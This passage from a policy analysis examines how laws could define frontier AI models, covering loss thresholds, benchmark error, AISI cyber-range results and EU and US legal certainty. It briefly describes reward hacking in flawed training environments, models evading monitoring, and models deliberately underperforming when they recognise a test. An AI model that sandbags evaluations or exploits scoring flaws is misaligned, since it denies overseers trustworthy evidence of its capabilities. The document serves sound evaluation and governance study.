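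Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning to become less reliable, and one possible milestone is a successor to them.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't suggest where to set the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. A legislature would have to settle all three before turning the idea into law.

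Regulators might have little time before models cross a threshold set by pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the model-evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) use OpenAI's figures for 13 models to estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

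The measurement would also have to be accurate, because the window Pachocki describes is only 0.02 wide, about as much as OpenAI's models used to improve in a year. The philosopher Toby Ord fears that the recent acceleration could be a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of test data.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three problems with basing a limit on it.

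**It misses much of what models can do.** Loss measures pre-training and doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces these figures:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
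| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

This is a strong argument, and OpenAI's own data support it. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pre-training, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based only on loss would hardly have detected the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's index began rising faster in 2024, when those models were emerging, but OpenAI's loss didn't start improving faster until 2026. Pachocki did propose using other measurements as well, so Kaplan's figures are a better argument against using perplexity alone than against using it at all.

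**Developers could game the threshold.** Kaplan argues that a company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. This would cost almost nothing, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). For instance, a company might leave code that resembles the test out of pre-training and teach it to the model afterwards.

In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman made much the same objection. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity was probably harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset. That suggests using several secret texts on different subjects. A developer could still lower its scores on all of them without knowing what they contained, but probably only by making its model worse at predicting text in general.

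A limit that applied only to pre-training would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in artificial environments, and if the scoring is flawed, it can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and according to 凤凰网, it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

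How serious this problem is depends on what else the law limits. California's compute count includes reinforcement learning, so a law that limited both perplexity and total compute would leave companies less room to switch. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train models. Stein-Perlman fears that this progress would accumulate while the limit was in place, so models could improve very suddenly once companies lifted it.

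Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall ability would capture much of what perplexity misses, but it would also bring back two difficulties that perplexity largely avoids, choosing benchmarks and eliciting a model's full ability.

### Who would run the test and change the limit?

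A one-year line would be the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone can test public models and keep a record of the best scores. It would also update automatically, without an official having to decide when. For a composite index, a regulator could use results from many organizations, but someone would have to choose new benchmarks and recalculate the scores.

Perplexity is much harder to check from outside. Customers normally get a model after post-training, which changes its predictions, so they can't use it to measure the model's perplexity after pre-training. A regulator would need access to the earlier version, but it couldn't safely send its test text to the developer, and the developer wouldn't want to send out the model's weights.

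Inspectors could run the test on the company's premises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside companies, and they could presumably run the test too. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks. If each company measured its loss on its own private code, nobody else could tell whether it had stayed within the limit.

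The regulator would need fresh text from time to time, in case the old text leaked. New text might be easier or harder to predict, so the regulator could run an old reference model on both and adjust the limit by the difference in its scores. This would work best if the new text covered the same subjects as the old.

Changing the limit itself would take more judgement. Pachocki would relax it when developers reached a milestone in monitoring their models. Tying the permitted level of ability to progress in safety is sensible, but someone would have to decide whether the new monitoring worked. Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, and that developers are unlikely to find a way soon.

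### General ability or danger?

All of these measures mainly test general ability, so they would miss a specialised model that could only design proteins, including deadly toxins. Perplexity on ordinary text or code wouldn't be a sensible test for such a model.

O’Shei (2026) makes a related objection about AI agents in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, arguing that a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show what it will do with access to someone's accounts. O’Shei would instead test in isolated environments whether the model completes tasks and respects the limits on its access.

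A regulator could make the general measures more specific, for example by building an index from hacking benchmarks alone or measuring loss on virology papers. The hacking index would probably be useful. Loss on virology papers would be less useful, because a model that predicts the papers well might still be unable to help a novice in a laboratory, or its developer might have trained it to refuse.

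General ability still matters if nobody knows which danger to test for. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reject dangerous-capability evaluations as the main trigger for a possible worldwide pause in AI training because the tests could miss an unforeseen danger. They prefer a compute threshold, which can apply before such a danger appears, but would use a broad set of capability tests to adjust it as training became more efficient.

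Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with that much compute score about 140 on an index. A year later, a company reaches 140 with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The regulator could lower the threshold to 4 × 10²⁵ for future models. Developers would still know before training whether the law applied to them, and an error of a few points on the index would move the threshold slightly instead of determining whether the law covered a particular model. The European Commission could already make this kind of change, but an American regulator couldn't under FRONTIER's July text.

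## How accurately a model's capabilities can be measured

Suppose a law covers any model that can solve at least 70% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. An evaluator gives a model 100 of these tasks and it solves 72. With a different 100 tasks of the same kind, the model could easily have scored 66% or 78%, so the result doesn't settle whether the law applies. A longer test would reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. It wouldn't fix leaked questions, tasks that were too easy, or a time limit that was too short, and these problems can change a score by much more than chance does.

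### How many tasks a threshold needs

Statisticians usually express chance variation as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. For a score p on n tasks, the standard formula is:

interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model scores 72% on 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 81%, which is too wide to show whether the model meets a 70% threshold. With 1,000 tasks, the interval is about 69% to 75%, which still includes 70%. The test would need more than 1,900 tasks for the whole interval to be above 70% at a score of 72%, and about 7,900 at a score of 71%.

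| Number of tasks | Clearly below 70% | Unclear | Clearly above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% or less | 61% to 78% | 79% or more |
| 1,000 | 67.0% or less | 67.1% to 72.7% | 72.8% or more |

A law therefore needs a rule for scores whose interval includes 70%. If it covered every model whose interval reached 70%, it would cover a model that scored 61% on the short test. If it required the whole interval to be above 70%, it would exclude a model that scored 78%. The first rule would produce more false positives and the second more false negatives, so legislators should probably choose between them instead of leaving the choice to whoever runs the test.

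*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate confidence intervals for language models' scores, but many evaluators still report scores without them. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating these intervals, notes that a 2-point gap between two models is often small enough to be due to chance, even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

The standard formula can also make a test look more precise than it is. It treats every answer as independent evidence, but an evaluator who asks 100 questions ten times each doesn't learn as much as one who asks 1,000 different questions. According to *evalci*, the standard error can more than triple once evaluators account for the dependence between answers. If it tripled, 1,000 answers would provide about as much information as 110 independent ones.

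Dangerous-capability evaluations are also often small, because experts have to write each task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard method for estimating the uncertainty in a score usually understates it badly when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, that method gives a margin of error of zero, while a method suited to small samples allows for a true success rate as low as about 83%.

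A law's wording also affects how accurately a model can be measured against it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the much larger set of similar questions an evaluator could have asked. The second is more uncertain, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions but not on the larger set. A law that covered models scoring "at least 70% on benchmark X" would be easier to apply, because an evaluator could rerun the same questions until the average score stabilized. But legislators presumably care about hacking ability in general rather than those particular questions, and the interval of 63% to 81% applies to the general ability.

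### Leaked questions

If test questions end up in a model's training data, the model may memorize the answers, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 65% of new tasks, but 20 of the 100 tasks in a test have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its expected score is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 100%, or 72%, so it would seem to meet a 70% threshold that it actually falls short of. Adding more tasks from the same leaked source would narrow the margin of error without correcting the overestimate.

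Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers can submit models for testing, so a company could get its score without seeing the questions. It would then have to trust that the questions and answers were correct, which is hard to accept if the score has legal consequences.

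The other solution is to write new questions. The newest questions are the least likely to have leaked, but there are usually very few of them. OpenAI wrote a new test for Astra, for example, but it had only 20 tasks.

### Tests that stop separating models

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that this was happening to hacking tests by July 2026. At the time, US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified benchmarking process for frontier models.

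Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, shows how much the choice of test can matter. It compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| The same, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| The same, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Full attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

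GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of Irregular's 22 narrower challenges at least once, so those can't show much further improvement. The Elite challenges were too hard for both models, so they don't show any difference between the two, even though every other row shows a large one.

Oddly, the older model in the first column did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. This may be chance, or people may be bad at judging what is hard for a model. Similarly, NIST examined the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A law that referred to "expert-level" tasks would depend on labels like these.

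Replacing saturated tests takes time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so the range could still measure improvement. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

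AISI has also revised its estimate of how quickly models are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Models that would take two years to reach a regulator's threshold at the slower rate would reach it in about 14 months at the faster one.

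### The Zero Energy test

AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI had left a weak route for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) explains that Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find its own way through a network that security experts had reviewed.

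*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate sections for corporate systems, management and research. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that automatically blocks attacks on individual computers. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no passwords. AISI gave it no help beyond stating its goal, which was to get the scrambled form of the research section's main administrator password. With that, the model could control the Windows computers in that section.

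AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. As well as applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before.

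Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking.
- No security staff were watching the network or responding to the attack.
- Some of Windows' protections for stored passwords were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
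- A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

The last of these was a setup error. AISI had meant the models to have to break into some outer computers before reaching the protected systems. Because of the mistake, the models could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach the protected services and login servers directly. They still had no passwords, but in effect they started like an attacker with a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

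Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was small, with no cloud services, old forgotten systems or careless employees for an attacker to exploit.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so sampling error hardly matters. Even a cautious calculation puts its true success rate under these conditions above about 73%. The main difficulty for a legal decision is whether the test conditions match the law. The result would be excellent evidence under a statute covering models that can take over a well-secured network from a foothold inside it, but suggestive at best if the statute covered models that can break in from outside while defenders respond.

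### How the testing budget changes the result

The same figures show how much a score can depend on the evaluator's time limit. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took about 15 hours or more, so a 12-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra would have failed most of its runs if AISI had stopped them after 36 hours.

A limit on computation could have had an even larger effect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. When AISI estimated how fast hacking ability is growing, it allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, about a 29th as much. The model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which would still buy about 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token. Under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI would probably have reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in none of its 12 attempts.

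Using the smaller limit for the earlier estimates was reasonable, since it lets AISI compare models over time. But relying on it to settle a legal question about what a model can do would be very misleading. For The Last Ones, AISI plots each model's progress against the number of tokens it has used, up to 100 million, which is more informative than a single score. A regulator could require developers to report results this way.

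Choosing the budget a law should specify is harder. An evaluator might reasonably stop at $1,000 per attempt, while a foreign intelligence service could spend $1 million. AISI also notes that better software around the model, or a person steering it, could improve the results. Evaluators make these choices, and others such as output limits, before testing begins. An output limit explains DeepSeek-R1's low rank in Hobbhahn and colleagues' study.

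### A laboratory trial with novices

Evaluators can watch a model hack a simulated network by itself. A model's ability to help make biological weapons is harder to assess because, in the usual scenario, a person does the laboratory work with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help improves novices' performance.

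Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly chose 77 who could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 people could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no scientific instruction.

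The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that together resemble the core steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles of a type not known to cause disease. The researchers who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Benchmarks suggested that AI should help a great deal. Leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, and Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on such tests. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, respectively.

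In the internet group, 5 of 76 people finished (6.6%), compared with 4 of 77 in the AI group (5.2%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the other group, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

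So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Whether the result is useful in law depends on whether the law measures help in percentage points or as a ratio. If the trigger is a 20-percentage-point rise in novices' success rate, the trial is good evidence that these models didn't meet it for these users, because even a generous reading of the figures allows for a rise of less than 10 points. But the trial can't show whether the models met a trigger defined as a doubling of the success rate.

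Hong and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. First, experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. For example, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Second, participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so encouraging participants to use AI more might not have changed much.

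This doesn't mean that benchmarks always exaggerate danger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because skilled users or better tools could get more from the same models. Models have also improved greatly since the trial. Two newer ones came out while it was running, and the researchers published the results almost six months after the last session. If a law required a trial like this before release, it would provide a much more realistic measurement than a benchmark, but the developer would usually have replaced the model by the time the results were available.

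### Why absence is harder to prove

One confirmed success is usually enough to prove that a model has a capability. The evaluator still has to check that the model hadn't already seen the answer or exploited a mistake in the test, but both checks concern a particular event, and other experts can examine the records.

To prove that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator has to rule out every other prompt, tool and budget that might have worked. AISI can say with confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve Zero Energy, but it can't be as sure that GPT-5.6 Sol is unable to. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" even for the models that succeeded.

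Chance also makes a run of failures weaker evidence of inability than it looks. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 54% chance of failing 12 times in a row, and an evaluator who stopped there would miss the ability. An attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and would spend about $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt. The evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it was below 1%.

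That calculation assumes the model does its best on every attempt. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a model that deliberately did badly in one attempt might do so in all 299, so running more attempts wouldn't reveal the problem. Evaluators can make a test look more like ordinary use, or retrain the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, but neither method is certain to work. A finding that a capability is absent is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the model was trying. Evaluators don't need that evidence when a model succeeds, because completing the task shows that it has the capability.

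The practical answer to incomplete evidence is to decide who has to act. OpenAI treated Astra as potentially Critical because it couldn't rule out that rating. Under early versions of SB 1047, a developer similarly had to rule out a hazardous capability before it could claim an exemption. Under such a rule, weak testing leads to more duties, which gives developers a reason to test well. But if the law required near-certainty, almost no model would qualify for an exemption.

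Any finding that a model lacks a capability should also expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that auditors state their assumptions so that the conclusion lapses when one of them stops being true. For a capability test, those assumptions would include the model's version, its tools and the budget for each attempt. A certificate stating that a model failed 59 times with up to 100 million tokens per attempt would be much more useful than one stating only that the model was safe, and it would clearly no longer apply once the developer retrained the model.

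### Which legal decisions can rely on these tests

Many legal decisions don't need a precise capability test, because differences between models are often far larger than the measurement errors. For example, no reasonable adjustment for chance would make the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy similar. Critics of capability-based triggers sometimes write as though a test had to be precise to be of any use in law.

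The safest use of a capability evaluation is to bring a model into a regulated class after evaluators have seen it perform a dangerous task. The European Commission could use a result like AISI's as part of its case for designating a model on its own initiative, and an American agency could do the same if Congress gave it the power. The developer could still dispute details of the test setup, such as the router error, but the regulator could base its defense on a specific observed event.

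Tests are also accurate enough for deciding which models need further testing. Suppose the legal threshold is a 70% success rate, and a regulator gives every large model 100 tasks and sends those that score above 60% for full testing. A model whose true success rate is 50% would be sent for full testing less than one time in 50. One whose true rate is 75% would be missed less than one time in 1,000, provided that it tried to solve the tasks and the evaluator gave it enough time. Most of the remaining errors would do little harm, because they would only send a model below the threshold for another test.

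Comparisons between models are somewhat less reliable, but they can still support a decision when the gap is wide. A developer contesting the EU's presumption could use such a comparison to show that its model is well behind the leaders. If the same evaluator tests all the models with the same tools and budget, many errors will affect them similarly. The developer's model still needs proper elicitation, because a developer seeking an exemption benefits from a low score.

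Tests are a poor basis for a permanent exemption, or for a heavy fine on a company whose model scored 72% when the threshold was 70%. It is also unwise to name a specific test in a statute. Zero Energy stopped being difficult much sooner than AISI expected, so a legislature that had chosen it as the legal test would have had to replace it before the law took effect.

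## Legal certainty: three example models under each law

If a law covers models that solve at least 70% of a set of hacking tasks, a developer whose model scores 72% may not be sure whether the law applies, but it knows what to measure. It wouldn't know that if the law instead covered models with "high levels of performance" at hacking. Courts in the EU and the United States usually accept that some facts are hard to prove, but they are less tolerant of rules that don't make clear which fact matters.

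### Legal certainty in the EU

In EU law, legal certainty is the principle that people must be able to know in advance what a rule requires of them. The usual test, set out in the European Court of Justice's *Belgium v Commission* (2005), is whether rules are clear and precise enough for people to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are" and act accordingly. The principle applies more strictly to rules that can have financial consequences, according to a European Court of Justice (2007) judgment on wrongly paid EU grants. A 2017 judgment, excerpted in Diaz Abad's *Case law of the CJEU on the Rule of Law* (2023), also requires EU legislation to define offences and penalties clearly.

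The courts apply this test less strictly than "unequivocally" suggests. In one case, Belgium complained that a regulation on job subsidies didn't make clear whether everyone under 25 counted as disadvantaged, or only those who had never had a regular paid job. The court considered the rule's purpose of helping people with no work experience find a first job. It also accepted that some uncertainty is inherent in certain rules, and asked only whether Belgium could resolve its doubts with enough confidence.

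Zalando's case is closer to the AI Act. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to count their users but doesn't specify how, and the Commission never adopted the delegated act that could have settled the method. The General Court rejected Zalando's argument that this violated legal certainty. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that a platform has to choose a reliable method that doesn't underestimate its number of users. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that without a common method the law applies unevenly.

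An AI developer would therefore probably lose if it argued only that the Commission hasn't adopted a delegated act on benchmarks. A better argument would be that its position differs from Zalando's. Zalando had to compare visits to its own website with a published number, while an AI developer has to compare its model with the "most advanced" ones without knowing which models those are or which of their abilities count.

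### Fair notice in the United States

American courts reach similar results through the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A law is void for vagueness if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court explained that a rule is vague because it is "unclear as to what fact must be proved", not because a fact is hard to prove.

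That case began when Fox broadcast brief swearing at two live awards shows and ABC showed a woman's naked buttocks for about seven seconds. The broadcasting regulator's guidance at the time treated brief incidents leniently. In 2004 the regulator adopted a stricter policy and applied it to the earlier broadcasts, fining ABC's stations nearly $1.24 million. The Supreme Court set the decisions aside because the broadcasters had no fair notice of the stricter policy, but it left the regulator free to change its policy.

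An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose it covers models that score at least 150 on an index, and a company releases a model in March that scores 145. In June the regulator lowers the threshold to 140. It could probably require the company to comply from then on, but it couldn't fairly fine the company for what it did in March.

Businesses get less protection from vague rules than individuals do when the rule is an economic one. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a local rule requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Supreme Court upheld the rule, reasoning that businesses "can be expected to consult relevant legislation in advance of action" and can often ask officials what a rule means. A company that clearly falls under a rule also can't win by arguing that it would be unclear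 to somebody else.

For this reason, a statute that used Executive Order 14110's phrase "high levels of performance" would probably survive a general challenge. GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over a hardened test network in all 12 runs, would qualify on almost any reading. The developer of a mediocre hacking model would have a better case, especially if the agency had never published a standard. Courts are also stricter when a vague rule affects speech, and a developer who publishes model weights might argue that this one does.

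The Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump's 2026 order on cyber capabilities doesn't define "covered frontier model", and the benchmarks are classified. A company that objected to the label could cite the Fox case, in which the Supreme Court considered harm to the broadcaster's reputation. But the court did so only because the regulator could also use its finding to increase later fines. The 2026 scheme is officially voluntary, so it may have no comparable legal consequence. If Congress attached penalties to a secret threshold, the government would probably have to privately tell each company whether its models were covered before punishing it.

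### Three models

Suppose that three companies finish models in December 2026, and that every law below is in force as written:

- **Model A** took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and $150 million of compute, but is only as good as the best model of a year earlier.
- **Model B** took 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Its developer distilled it from a larger model, and it matches the best models available.
- **Model C** took 5 × 10²³ operations, mostly on biological sequences. It is useless as a chatbot but can help design a dangerous virus.

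The table gives each result and the earliest point at which the developer could have known it with reasonable confidence.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110's reporting duty | Covered; before training | Not covered; before training | Covered; before training |
| SB 1047, Senate version of May 2024 | Covered; before training | Probably covered; before release | Not covered; before training |
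| SB 1047, final text | Covered; before training | Not covered; before training | Not covered; before training |
| AI Act's presumption | Covered unless rebutted; before training | Not covered; before training | Not covered; before training |
| AI Act's designation power | Possible; only after a decision | Likely candidate; only after a decision | Not available; before training |
| SB 53 | Covered; before training | Not covered; before training | Not covered; before training |
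| No more than a year behind the best | Borderline; before release | Covered; before release | Not covered; before training |

In 16 of the 21 results, the developer could have known before training whether its model would be covered. But the only tests that cover Model B, probably the most dangerous general-purpose model of the three, leave its developer unsure until the model exists.

**Model A** exceeds every compute threshold in the table, and its developer could have worked that out from the training plan. SB 53 would require the company to set capability thresholds only if it also had more than $500 million in revenue. The cost condition in SB 1047's final text is slightly less predictable because it depends on prices when training starts. A training run approved at $105 million in January could cost $95 million by June.

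Under the AI Act, the developer's problem is getting the model out of the systemic-risk class. Although the model's compute is 20 times the threshold, being a year behind the frontier is a good argument against the presumption. But the developer has to present its arguments when it notifies the Commission, which is probably before training, and a developer spending $150 million doesn't expect its model to be a year behind. The Act doesn't clearly give it a second chance if the model turns out weaker than expected.

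The last row also depends on small differences in wording. Model A is exactly a year behind, so the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* covers it. The Frontier Model Forum's definition doesn't, because Model A only matches the best model from a year earlier rather than outperforming it.

**Model B.** The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 still had the benchmark condition. It covered a model trained with enough compute that the model "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Model B almost certainly performs that well. Its developer could argue that the performance comes from the larger model and not from Model B's own compute. The wording gives that argument some support, but accepting it would defeat the purpose of the condition, which was to cover capable models that need little compute.

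Model B is also in the AI Act's systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, even if the Commission never designates it. Read literally, Article 52(1) then gives its developer two weeks to notify the Commission. But the Commission's guidelines tie that duty to compute thresholds until a delegated act adds other criteria, and the developer has no official test for high-impact capabilities. A legal certainty argument would be strongest here, particularly if the Commission tried to fine the developer for the period before it made a decision. A designation under Annex XIII is easier to defend because its duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer.

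Even the compute count is open to dispute. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, but the law firm DLA Piper reads them as requiring a distilled model to include the original model's compute, at least for the 10²³ threshold that helps identify general-purpose models. If that also applied at 10²⁵, Model B would exceed the threshold as long as the larger model had taken more than 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which it almost certainly did. DLA Piper may be referring to cases where developers start from the larger model's weights, because the guidelines do count the compute used to produce those.

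**Model C.** Only the executive order would have covered this model, because it had a separate limit of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The developer would have known this before training. A compute threshold can therefore cover a specialised danger and give developers plenty of notice, if legislators know which field to worry about. But the same limit would also have covered a harmless protein model of the same size, which might cost only about $350,000 to train.

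### Who should write and update the definition?

Fixed compute thresholds will miss more models like B as training becomes more efficient. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), is the fullest legal analysis of how to deal with this. It describes an approach in which Congress enacts a broad definition, which provides democratic legitimacy, and an agency uses its technical expertise to write a more detailed one.

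Under this arrangement, developers get notice from the regulation. In *Defining "Frontier AI"*, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) explain that an agency's rules should be concrete enough that those subject to them know what the agency regulates.

In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and LawAI describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years afterwards. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on California's draft, LawAI warns that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete.

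Updating a regulation is also slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments, publish the final rule, and then wait 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. This can take from a few months to several years, and White House review of major rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten these steps or set deadlines. An agency can also skip some of them for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on exports of AI chips to China. Skipping the waiting period is useful in an emergency, but it gives developers less time to learn about a new threshold and adjust their plans.

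The agency also needs broad enough powers. Suppose Congress adopted the benchmark condition from the May 2024 version of SB 1047, and an agency announced each year how much compute was then needed to match a 2024 model. If the figure for 2026 was 10²⁴ operations, Model B's developer would know before training that the law applied. But LawAI points out that developers could challenge those figures in court if Congress hadn't expressly authorised the agency to set them. Even with that authority, the agency might not be able to add a different kind of test later, such as a capability threshold for models that need very little compute.

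LawAI also discusses a definition based on what regulators already know. US law requires special approval for any chemical that isn't on an official list of substances made in the country, so a manufacturer can check the list. A similar rule for AI would cover unfamiliar models and stop covering them once regulators understood them. But every new AI model differs from earlier ones in some way, so somebody would have to decide whether it was similar enough to a known one. LawAI accepts that such a definition might be hard to apply.

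### What each trigger rewards

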